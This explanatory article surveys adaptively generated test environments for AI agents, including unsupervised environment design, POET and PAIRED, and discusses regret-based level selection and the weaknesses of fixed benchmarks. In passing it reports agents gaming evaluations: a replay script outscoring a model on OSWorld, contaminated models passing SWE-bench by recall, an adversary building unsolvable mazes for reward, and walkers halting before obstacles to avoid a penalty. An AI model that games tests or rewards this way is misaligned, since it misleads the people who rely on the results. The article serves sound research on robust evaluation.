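# Adaptively generated environments as stress tests of AI agents

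## How agents are tested and what a fixed test suite can miss

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Examples include a program that walks a simulated robot over rough ground and a language model that books a flight by clicking through a website. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the rules that determine what effects its actions have.

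Developers usually test an agent by counting how many tasks it completes in a fixed test suite, a list of tasks chosen beforehand that stays the same for every agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a well-known example with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a language model has to resolve a real issue in the code. According to *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), most current evaluations of agents also use environments and tools that do not change.

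The alternative is adaptive search, in which a procedure runs the agent, measures its performance, and uses the result to decide which environment to build next, usually to find one where the agent fails. The idea developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most of the early systems generated environments for training agents rather than for testing them. Adaptive search is attractive for testing because it might find an obstacle that nobody anticipated and that no list would therefore contain. Whether it can do so depends on which environments it can build and how it chooses among them.

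### A mouse in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese on a 13 by 13 grid. The agent moves the mouse up, down, left or right. An attempt ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.999 for each step after the first. The total reward from one attempt is called the return. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, the highest possible return is 0.999^(d−1), which is about 0.99 for ten steps and 0.91 for a hundred.

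A level is one fully specified maze, with its walls, starting square and cheese. The design space is the set of all levels that a given generator can produce. Even in this toy example, each of the 169 squares can be open or walled, which allows 2^169 wall patterns, or roughly 7 × 10^50, before counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese. A fixed suite of mazes covers only a tiny part of the design space.

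### Why a list misses failures

A sensible-looking test suite can miss an agent that has learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a simulated mouse, on randomly generated mazes that always had cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the empty corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent would have scored very well on a thousand new mazes in the style of the training mazes, because the cheese would have been in that corner every time.

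Adding a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere can still miss the fault. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) shows that a network from the same line of experiments ignores the cheese in some mazes and goes straight to it in others, so a short list could happen to contain only the second sort. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents more systematically, keeping the walls and the starting square constant while moving the cheese through 122 positions. They found that some agents still had blind spots at particular squares, even after training designed to prevent the fault. The possible situations in a warehouse or on a road are much harder to enumerate, and Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), doubt that anyone could list every relevant edge case.

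Fixed test suites also become less informative over time, because people and training procedures adapt to them. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) traces this concern in reinforcement learning back to 2011. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that developers who have no held-out tasks to check against may unintentionally take shortcuts that work only on the tasks in the suite.

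D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that a simple script can outscore a leading model on fixed test suites for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from one successful run by a leading model, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays the recording without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a widely used suite of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model it copied. On the phone suite MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5%, against 32.7% for the model.

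If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0.97 for p = 0.5 and k = 5. If every attempt starts from the same state and the same clicks have the same effects, a recording of one successful attempt will succeed every time it is replayed. On the researchers' own suite, DigiWorld, which varies the data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the replay script's score fell to 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%.

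A fixed test suite can hide an agent's failures if the agent's language model was trained on the tasks and their solutions, because the model may pass by recalling the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this contamination as a reason to abandon that suite. A fixed suite can also record failures when the agent is right. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

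Held-out tasks are the usual remedy for memorising, and a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate scenarios for training, validation and final testing. For agents that manage communication networks, it suggests holding back scenarios with link failures, days of high load and rare congestion. But a held-out set still contains only scenarios that somebody thought of.

### Three ways to choose a level

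A generator needs a precise statement of what it may vary. Dennis and colleagues provide one with the underspecified environment, a decision problem with free parameters. An ordinary decision problem in reinforcement learning consists of the possible states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, a reward, and a discount for delayed rewards. The underspecified version adds a set Θ of free parameters, and choosing a value θ from Θ yields a level. For the maze, θ gives the position of every wall, the start and the goal. Parameters can also change over time, such as a sequence of pushes on the joints of a simulated robot. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the automatic choice of θ for an agent in training.

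Let U(π, θ) stand for the return that policy π can expect on level θ. Three ways of choosing θ recur in the literature:

- **At random.** Draw θ from Θ without regard to π. This is domain randomisation.
- **By lowest return.** Choose the θ that makes U(π, θ) as small as possible.
- **By highest regret.** Choose the θ that makes max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ) as large as possible, where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

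An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. Training can aim for the policy that minimizes its largest regret across all levels, a rule called minimax regret.

Four invented mazes show how the rules differ. In each, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for delay, so its expected return equals its success rate.

| Maze | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret |
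|---|---|---|---|
| A: sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: long detour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: one turn | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Random selection picks each of the four mazes a quarter of the time. The agent's average return over many draws is about 0.36, but this figure combines its own failures with its zero on maze A, which gives no information about the agent because no agent could solve it. Choosing the maze with the lowest return doesn't distinguish A from B, because the agent scores zero on both. Choosing the maze with the highest regret selects B, where the zero reflects a real weakness in the agent.

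The tie between A and B causes problems in practice. Dennis and colleagues rewarded a maze-building program only for lowering the agent's return, so the program could earn reward by making the goal unreachable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent by the same rule, it did not perform capably on any level. One repair is to discard unsolvable levels first. On a solvable maze the best possible success rate is 1, so regret is 1 minus the agent's success rate, and the two rules agree. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that a failure score of this kind worked well when restricted to solvable levels, but poorly without that restriction because it favoured impossible levels.

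All of this relies on the first column of numbers in the table, which is hard to fill in outside toy problems. For a maze, a standard shortest-path algorithm gives the exact answer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains that for most tasks the best policy is unknown, so exact regret can't be computed. Researchers estimate it instead. A common estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. The agent has never solved maze B, so its highest return there is 0 and its estimated regret is also 0, the same as for the sealed maze A. The estimate therefore misses levels that can be solved but on which the agent has always failed.

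Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a similar problem in a harder maze, where the mouse must collect keys to open chests and rarely does well by luck on the levels that would reveal its fault. One of their regret-based methods did worse than drawing levels at random when it used the estimate instead of exact regret. Another way to supply the missing number is to use a reference agent, a second agent whose success shows that a level can be solved, provided that agent is good enough.

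### Training on a level and testing with it

A developer can train an agent on generated levels, or a tester can run a frozen agent, one no longer being trained, on them and record where it fails. Samvelyan's thesis treats these uses separately, with one part on training robust agents and another on diagnosing finished ones.

Testing and training call for different levels. Maze B is the most useful of the four for testing, because it is solvable but the agent never solves it. It may be nearly worthless for training, since an agent that never reaches the goal never receives a reward to learn from. Maze C is better for training because the agent solves it sometimes but not always, and Rutherford and colleagues train on levels of this kind. As a test, C is weaker evidence, because the agent can already solve it sometimes and would probably solve it reliably with a little more practice. Training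 procedures also fit levels to the agent's current ability, so a developer who later reuses those levels as a test is testing the agent on levels it has practised and may have mastered by the end of training.

Selecting levels by high regret also has limitations. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that training only on the highest-regret levels can stall learning, because the generator keeps returning levels on which the agent cannot reduce its regret, although it could still improve on others. This does not affect tests of a frozen agent, which is not learning. But regret also favours easy levels, in both training and testing. When the reward shrinks with the time taken, failing a ten-step maze forfeits 0.99 and failing a hundred-step maze only 0.91, so the search prefers the easiest level that the agent fails. Dennis and colleagues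 consider this a benefit because the learner progresses gradually. A tester sees simple, convincing failures first, but long, intricate ones rank lower.

A level generator's success in training agents is only indirect evidence that it is useful for testing them. An agent that does well at zero-shot transfer, meaning on levels of a kind it never trained on, has learned something useful from its training levels, but the same generator might not find the agent's remaining faults. To measure those faults directly, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, gave each finished agent ten attempts at every one, and picked out the small percentage on which that agent did worst. Since some of these failures were bad luck, they ran the agent again on those levels and reported the second result. On Minigrid, a standard family of grid mazes, most training methods had performed similarly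 on a set of hand-designed levels. Their results differed more on each agent's worst levels, where the researchers' new method was clearly ahead. This test selects from a random sample rather than searching adaptively, because the agent's behaviour has no influence on which levels the generator produces. It may also need a great many draws to find rare failures.

### Obstacles inside and outside the design space

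An unanticipated obstacle is a condition that hinders the agent and that the test's designers did not list. Some of these obstacles are inside the design space, meaning that the generator could produce them but nobody had thought of that particular setting or combination. For example, the mouse might start beside the corner, with a wall that forces it to walk away from the cheese before it can approach it. Other obstacles are outside the design space. A generator that places only walls, a mouse and some cheese will never produce a door that locks behind the mouse, or a second mouse that gets to the cheese first, no matter how long it runs or how well it scores its levels.

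Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese lay away from the corner (the upper left one in their version). When mazes were drawn at random, agents kept heading for the corner until such mazes made up about 10% of the total. When mazes were selected by regret, 1% was enough to change this behavior, because the search picked such mazes far more often than they occurred. The experiment concerned training, but the effect comes from the search itself, so a search used in testing can also amplify a rare condition, provided the generator can produce it.

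The researchers also set the share to zero. Some of their methods make new mazes by editing old ones. When the edits could only change walls and move the mouse's starting square, no maze with displaced cheese arose, and the agents kept the fault. When the edits could also move the cheese, the search filled up with mazes that exposed the fault, and the fault disappeared. Levels were scored the same way in both cases, which differed only in whether edits could move the cheese. The researchers knew about the fault before they began and wrote the edit that exposes it, so they showed how far a search can reach, but not that it can discover an obstacle nobody had in mind.

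Even a large design space leaves some obstacles out. DigiWorld offers over 3.2 million configurations, but they vary only the task's details, the data in an app, its appearance and its opening screen, so none includes a message that pops up halfway through a task. DigiWorld's designers could add one, though each addition makes it harder to know the best possible result on a level. A wider design space can include more obstacles that nobody listed, but it will also include more tasks that can't be completed. D'Oro and colleagues warn that without automatic checks, a substantial fraction of generated tasks may be impossible, incoherent or already complete at the start.

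## POET: obstacle courses that evolve alongside walking agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Uber AI Labs, introduced an algorithm that builds obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. The algorithm, also called POET, starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and has no target course. The researchers built it mainly for training, but they also suggested that such a system could help test self-driving cars by uncovering important edge cases.

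### The stepping-stone argument

POET is based on the argument that pursuing a hard goal directly often fails. A search that rewards each bit of progress can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Reaching that solution may require intermediate results, called stepping stones, that look no closer to the goal.

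In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, evolution produced a successful robot in only 3 of 40 runs. Selecting robots at random did about as well, with 4 of 40. They then tried novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing far from where earlier robots finished. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs.

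Novelty search works poorly when there are endless uninteresting ways to be new. After Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. One remedy is a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet before it can produce offspring. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied this idea to mazes and agents that evolve together. A maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it, and an agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex and the agents continued to solve them, without any measure of novelty.

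Because an existing agent had to solve every new maze, difficulty could increase only slowly and by chance. POET accepts a course even if no walker can finish it yet, as long as one gets far enough to make further training seem worthwhile.

### The walker and its courses

The walker has a body and two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. A small neural network takes in 24 numbers, including ten distance readings of the terrain, and controls the four motors. At each time step the walker earns

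130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque).

A walker that falls loses 100 points, and the attempt ends. Otherwise the attempt ends when the walker reaches the far end or after 2,000 time steps. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which in their experience requires a reasonably efficient walk.

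Five obstacle parameters describe a course:

| Parameter | Value when first added | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

POET sets stump height, gap width and step height as ranges, and the simulator draws each obstacle's size from the matching range. POET also stores the random seed for these draws. The parameters and the seed together specify one level, so POET can rebuild the same course exactly.

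### How the algorithm works

POET maintains a list of pairs, each made up of a course and the agent that trains on it. In the main experiments the list held 20 pairs. At regular intervals POET adds new courses in four steps:

1. **Mutation.** A course can produce altered copies once its agent scores at least 200 on it. POET makes up to 512 copies, changes some of their parameters and gives each a new seed. Each copy inherits its parent's agent.
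2. **Filtering.** The inherited agent attempts the new course. POET keeps the course only if the agent scores between 50 and 300.
3. **Ranking.** POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's parameters and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
4. **Admission.** Starting with the most novel course, POET tries out all the current agents on it, gives it the best one and applies the filter again. When the list is full, the oldest pairs drop out.

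Wang and colleagues' pseudocode ranks courses by novelty in this way, but in their description of the experiments, the lowest-scoring courses enter first when too many pass the filter.

Between these rounds, each agent trains on its own course by a method called evolution strategies. The method makes 512 randomly altered copies of the agent's network, runs each one on the course, and shifts the network toward the alterations that scored well. If w stands for the network's weights, E for the score on the course, ε₁ to εₙ for the random alterations, σ for their size and α for the learning rate, one training step is

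w ← w + (α / nσ) × Σ E(w + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

POET also transfers agents between courses. It periodically tries every agent on every other course, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best candidate outscores the course's current agent, a copy of the candidate replaces that agent.

### A detour through stumps

In *POET*, a shorter companion article, Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) describe a run in which the agent on the original flat course learned to move forward in a crouch, without ever standing up. At iteration 400 it scored 298, well above the 230 needed to solve the course. The algorithm then made a copy of the flat course with small stumps, where the crouching agent scored only 207 because it kept stumbling.

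Over several hundred more iterations, the agent on the new course learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent with a score of 311. Further training on flat ground raised the score to 349. When the researchers trained the crouching agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it reached only 309 and never learned to stand.

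The episode illustrates the stepping-stone argument, since training on a harder course led to a better walk on flat ground. It also shows how a generated level can reveal a weakness in an agent that passes a simpler test. The crouching walker would have passed a test on flat ground, but a slightly altered course showed how fragile its gait was. The designers had themselves included stumps in the list of obstacles, but it was surprising that practice on stumps would improve walking on flat ground.

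### Comparisons with simpler training

Wang and colleagues first checked whether an agent could learn POET's courses directly. They chose three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They trained five agents from scratch on each course with evolution strategies, for up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

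A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, a series of courses of increasing difficulty. Wang and colleagues started an agent on flat ground and raised the obstacle parameters a small step toward a target course each time the agent scored 200. They gave the agent as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and all its ancestors.

The researchers graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, and roughness of at least 4.5. A course that meets one condition is "challenging", two make it "very challenging", and all three make it "extremely challenging". The corresponding values in the standard hard version of this walking task are 2, 3 and 1. Agents trained with the direct curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the two harder grades.

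These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course POET had already solved. They show that POET solves courses that direct training doesn't, but not that it could solve a course someone else had picked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee this.

Transfer seems to account for much of the difference. In each of the three main runs, POET made about 19,000 replacement attempts, each testing all the agents from other courses on one course, and 49% to 54% of these attempts replaced that course's current agent. The stronger evidence is that POET solved no extremely challenging courses in three further runs with transfer switched off.

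### Enhanced POET

The original algorithm eventually ran short of new courses because five parameters with fixed maximums allow limited variety. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced the parameters with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start simple and can become more intricate as mutations add nodes and connections to the network.

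This change required a new measure of novelty, since the courses no longer had stump heights or gap widths to compare. The researchers instead compared courses by how the agents rank on them. For instance, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and may rank last on flat ground but first where there are high stumps to step over. POET runs all current and past agents on a course, clips extremely high and low scores, and converts the scores to ranks spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

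An invented example with three agents shows what this measure picks up:

| Course | Scores of agents A, B, C | Ranks of agents A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 280, 250, 220 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 120, 180, 240 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Rough ground | 180, 150, 120 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The distance between flat ground and high stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. The distance between flat ground and rough ground is zero, even though rough ground lowers every agent's score by 100 points. The measure is therefore good for finding courses that distinguish between agents, but it does not detect an obstacle that hinders all of them equally.

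The new measure requires no knowledge of the terrain, but it takes more computation. On the original obstacle courses, where the old measure also works, POET needed about 82% more training steps with the new measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues also made transfers harder. An agent from another course now has to beat the highest of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the new course. The share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, yet POET solved equally difficult courses with about 20% less computation. Many of the original transfers had probably succeeded through lucky scores, so the high replacement rate in the first experiments is weak evidence of how much transfer helped. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues adapted POET to a simple video game in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*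 (2022) and found that transfers between dissimilar groups of levels were rare but crucial.

To track progress, the 2020 paper introduced a count of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far in the run and some agent eventually solves it. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 in Enhanced POET, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve.

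In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation, that a walker's network of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for harder terrain. When they reran Enhanced POET with half as many active courses, the count slowed after about 13,000 iterations. A smaller fixed network solved far fewer courses, while networks that could grow kept up a steady pace. Each result rests on only two runs, and the growing networks also used a different training method. Still, the difference between the two fixed networks suggests that the count depends on the walker as well as on the supply of new terrain.

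### POET as a tester

The filter that helps POET train its agents removes many of the courses that a tester would want most. A fall subtracts 100 points, so a walker that falls must already have scored 150 to finish with the required 50. That is about half of the crouching walker's score on the entire flat course. If an obstacle near the start trips every walker, POET discards the course, whether the obstacle is impossible or just unfamiliar.

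This makes sense for training. The choice of threshold also affects what a search can explore. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) found this in an artificial world of coloured creatures, which could reproduce only after settling on ground that resembled their own colours. When the researchers required a 95% match, the creatures' colours reached an average of 51 out of 216 possible categories over a run. With a 75% match, they reached all 216. With no requirement, the creatures eventually stopped trying to settle and the world stopped changing. A tester who simply removed POET's lower limit would have a different problem, because the list would fill with courses that no walker could cross.

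Dharna and colleagues' video game version has a filter better suited to testing. The agent must carry a key to a door while enemies chase it, and a mutation can easily make a level impossible. The researchers keep a level if a planning program, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves, can win it and an agent that moves at random can't. The planner is the reference agent, so a level on which the learning agent always fails can stay in the list. The filter needs a simulator fast enough for the planner to look ahead, and it may still reject some solvable levels because the planner has only 40 milliseconds per move.

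Each course that POET solves comes with a walker that has crossed it, which proves the course can be solved. Those courses could be used to test other agents. Nasir and colleagues did something similar. They took the 20 latest courses from each of four training methods and ran each method's agents on the 60 courses from the other three. Even the best method's agents left 10% of the courses unsolved. But each method had adapted its courses to its own walkers, so the experiment didn't search for weaknesses in the agents being tested. Once collected, such courses are a fixed test suite.

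A developer with one finished agent would also have to change how POET uses agents, because POET trains specialists. When Wang and colleagues ran 80 agents from Enhanced POET on one another's courses, the agents mostly failed on courses created much later than their own and had limited success even on earlier ones. The stored seed makes each agent more specialised still, because the agent practises on one exact layout. *ACCEL*, a later method that *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) compares with POET, trains a single generalist instead. Specialists can be expected to fail on unfamiliar courses, so a developer learns little from those failures about the faults of an agent meant to walk anywhere. To test such an agent, a developer could freeze it, run the mutation step against it and use separate reference agents to check which of its failures were avoidable. Ranking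 courses by novelty would still help keep the search from returning the same failure repeatedly, a problem that later researchers tackled with archives of diverse failures.

POET can only find obstacles that its terrain generator can produce. The original version can arrive at combinations that nobody tried, such as high stumps between wide gaps on very rough ground, but Wang and colleagues designed every type of obstacle in them. Enhanced POET can also produce shapes that nobody designed, which makes an unanticipated obstacle much more plausible. But its terrain network returns a single height for each horizontal position, so it can't create an overhang or a low ceiling. It also can't weaken a motor, and neither version can change the ground's friction to reveal that a walker slips on ice.

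## PAIRED: an adversary rewarded for difficult but solvable mazes

POET keeps a course only if a walker's score lies between two thresholds its designers set by hand. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues replaced such thresholds with a comparison between two agents, in a method called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). A neural network called the adversary builds levels, and both agents attempt them. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist serves as a reference. The adversary earns a large reward for a level on which the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly. It earns nothing for a sealed maze, where both fail, and little for an easy one, where both succeed.

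### One round of training

In the maze experiments, the adversary works on a grid of 15 by 15 squares with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares to fill. It chooses the starting square, then the goal, and then has 50 moves for placing walls. A move onto an occupied square does nothing, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. The adversary sees the whole grid as it builds, but the agents see only a patch of 5 by 5 squares and the direction they are facing, so they have to explore and remember what they have seen.

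Both agents attempt the finished maze several times. If the antagonist's returns are A₁ to Aₙ and the protagonist's are P₁ to Pₙ, the adversary's reward is

max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − (P₁ + … + Pₙ) / n.

This is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, with the antagonist's best attempt standing in for the best possible return. An agent that reaches the goal at step t, out of at most T steps, earns 1 − 0.9 × t/T. An agent that never reaches it earns 0. An invented round with T = 250 and four attempts each might go like this:

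| Attempt | Antagonist | Protagonist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal at step 50, return 0.82 | no goal, return 0 |
| 2 | goal at step 100, return 0.64 | goal at step 200, return 0.28 |
| 3 | no goal, return 0 | no goal, return 0 |
| 4 | no goal, return 0 | no goal, return 0 |

The antagonist's best return is 0.82 and the protagonist's average is 0.07, so the estimated regret is 0.75. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the adversary and antagonist networks to raise the regret and the protagonist network to lower it. Once the protagonist averages 0.80 on this maze, the adversary's reward for it is only 0.02, so the adversary has to build a harder maze to get a higher reward.

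Using the antagonist's best attempt partly makes up for a mediocre antagonist, as long as it sometimes succeeds. Suppose both agents reach a goal worth 1 on half of their attempts. The difference between their averages is zero, although the true regret is 0.5. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Subtracting the protagonist's average of 0.5 gives a regret estimate that averages about 0.44.

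The order in which the adversary places things also matters. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that went through the grid one square at a time, choosing what to put on each. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version above. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Both agents fail on those, so the regret is zero and the adversary has nothing to learn from.

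### What the theorems guarantee

PAIRED is meant to produce a minimax regret policy, and Dennis and colleagues prove a theorem showing why such a policy is desirable. Suppose every return counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that does the same.

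In the proof, C is the gap. The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret below C on all levels, because at worst it gets a poor success instead of a good one, or a bad failure instead of a mild one on an impossible level. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

Other rules can select a policy that fails. In one of the paper's examples, a policy earns 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success on all of them. Five rival policies each earn 100 on four of the levels and 0 on the remaining one. If the levels are equally frequent, the rivals average 80, so domain randomisation selects a policy that fails on one level. The steady policy's largest regret is 25 and each rival's is 100, so minimax regret selects the steady policy. In a second example, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another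 earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximising the lowest return selects the first policy, which succeeds on neither level.

The reward in the maze experiments doesn't meet the theorem's demanding conditions. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. The theorem would apply if every success earned the same reward.

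A separate theorem shows that the protagonist in PAIRED's training plays a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning none can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist can't gain by changing their strategies together either. The adversary and antagonist then act as a single opponent in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the theorem follows from a classical result about such games.

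Without this coordination, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, and the antagonist may itself do badly. For example, suppose the adversary can also place locked doors and keys, but neither agent can use a key. The adversary gains nothing by building a maze that requires a key, because the antagonist would fail it too, and without such mazes the antagonist gains nothing by learning to use keys. Since neither can gain by changing alone, this is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist still fails at every locked door.

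Both theorems apply only to levels in the design space, because the maximum regret is taken over those levels. If the adversary can place only walls, a policy could have zero regret on every maze the adversary can build and still fail in a maze with a locked door.

### Transfer to new mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels, with an adversary that minimises the agent's return, and with a population of such adversaries and agents, which was their closest approximation of POET. Only PAIRED's adversary kept building mazes with longer solvable paths. The researchers then tested zero-shot transfer on mazes designed by hand. They trained each method five times and gave every resulting agent ten attempts per maze. The success rates on the two hardest mazes were:

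| Test maze | PAIRED | Return-minimising adversary | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so 18% means nine successes. The agents had never trained on the test mazes, but the researchers picked the training settings using a validation set that included a different labyrinth and a different maze, so they had tuned the method partly on mazes of the same type.

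The adversary learned to arrange walls into something like the corridors of a maze, although nobody had programmed it to build mazes and random placement would almost never produce one. This is good evidence that a learned search can find structured obstacles that its designers did not specify, but weaker evidence that the search is thorough. PAIRED's protagonist still failed 60% of its attempts on Labyrinth and 82% on Maze, so either the adversary had missed the underlying weaknesses or training had not fixed them.

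In a second experiment, the agent controlled a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the adversary applied extra turning forces to its joints. The researchers raised the limit on these forces from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary made the task impossible and the agent's return dropped to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. When the researchers later varied the robot's mass and friction, the agent trained with PAIRED performed better.

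Since the adversary could not control mass or friction, training inside a design space can evidently help outside it. A search for failures is still limited to that space, so this adversary could reveal only failures caused by pushes on the joints.

The hopper's adversary saw only the time step and applied the same forces to both agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics trial that lacked such a safeguard and failed. The adversary could change a joint's resistance during an attempt, and it appeared to push the protagonist noticeably harder than the antagonist. The researchers never established how it distinguished the two agents, though they may have moved differently enough for it to tell them apart. The estimated regret then measured unequal treatment as well as any weakness in the protagonist. A tester can avoid this by fixing the whole level, including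 any disturbances, before either agent starts.

### Websites instead of mazes

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to websites in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. Their adversary chooses how many pages a site has and fills them from a stock of 40 elements, such as text boxes, menus and shopping carts. Of these, 26 are active, meaning each adds an item to the agent's instructions, such as a first name to enter. The other 14 are passive and serve mostly as distractions.

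The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. Early in training the two agents earned almost the same returns, so the regret was too small to guide the adversary. Gur and colleagues therefore stopped assigning fixed roles and treated whichever agent did better as the antagonist. If the agents' returns are R₁ and R₂, the new estimate is

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂) / 2,

which is half the difference between them, whichever is ahead. The researchers also added a budget, which pushes the adversary to add more elements when the better agent is earning positive returns and to leave spaces empty when its returns are negative.

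With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels. The test sites, which the agents had not seen in training, included a login page, a flight booking form and a shop. In the earlier maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues found that flexible roles did worse than a fixed antagonist, and blamed the loss of coordination between adversary and antagonist. The two results suggest that coordination helps less when the agents are so evenly matched that a fixed antagonist produces hardly any signal.

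The researchers built the test sites as new arrangements of the same 40 elements. An adversary limited to these elements can surround a login button with distractions in a way nobody planned, but it can't make a session expire halfway through a booking.

### When training goes wrong

The adversary is hard to train because it makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, and that reward depends on two agents that are themselves changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) documents two ways training breaks down. In mazes, the adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing task, where 12 control points define a track, the protagonist fell behind early and never recovered. The adversary kept producing simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive, and after 5 million training steps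 the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track.

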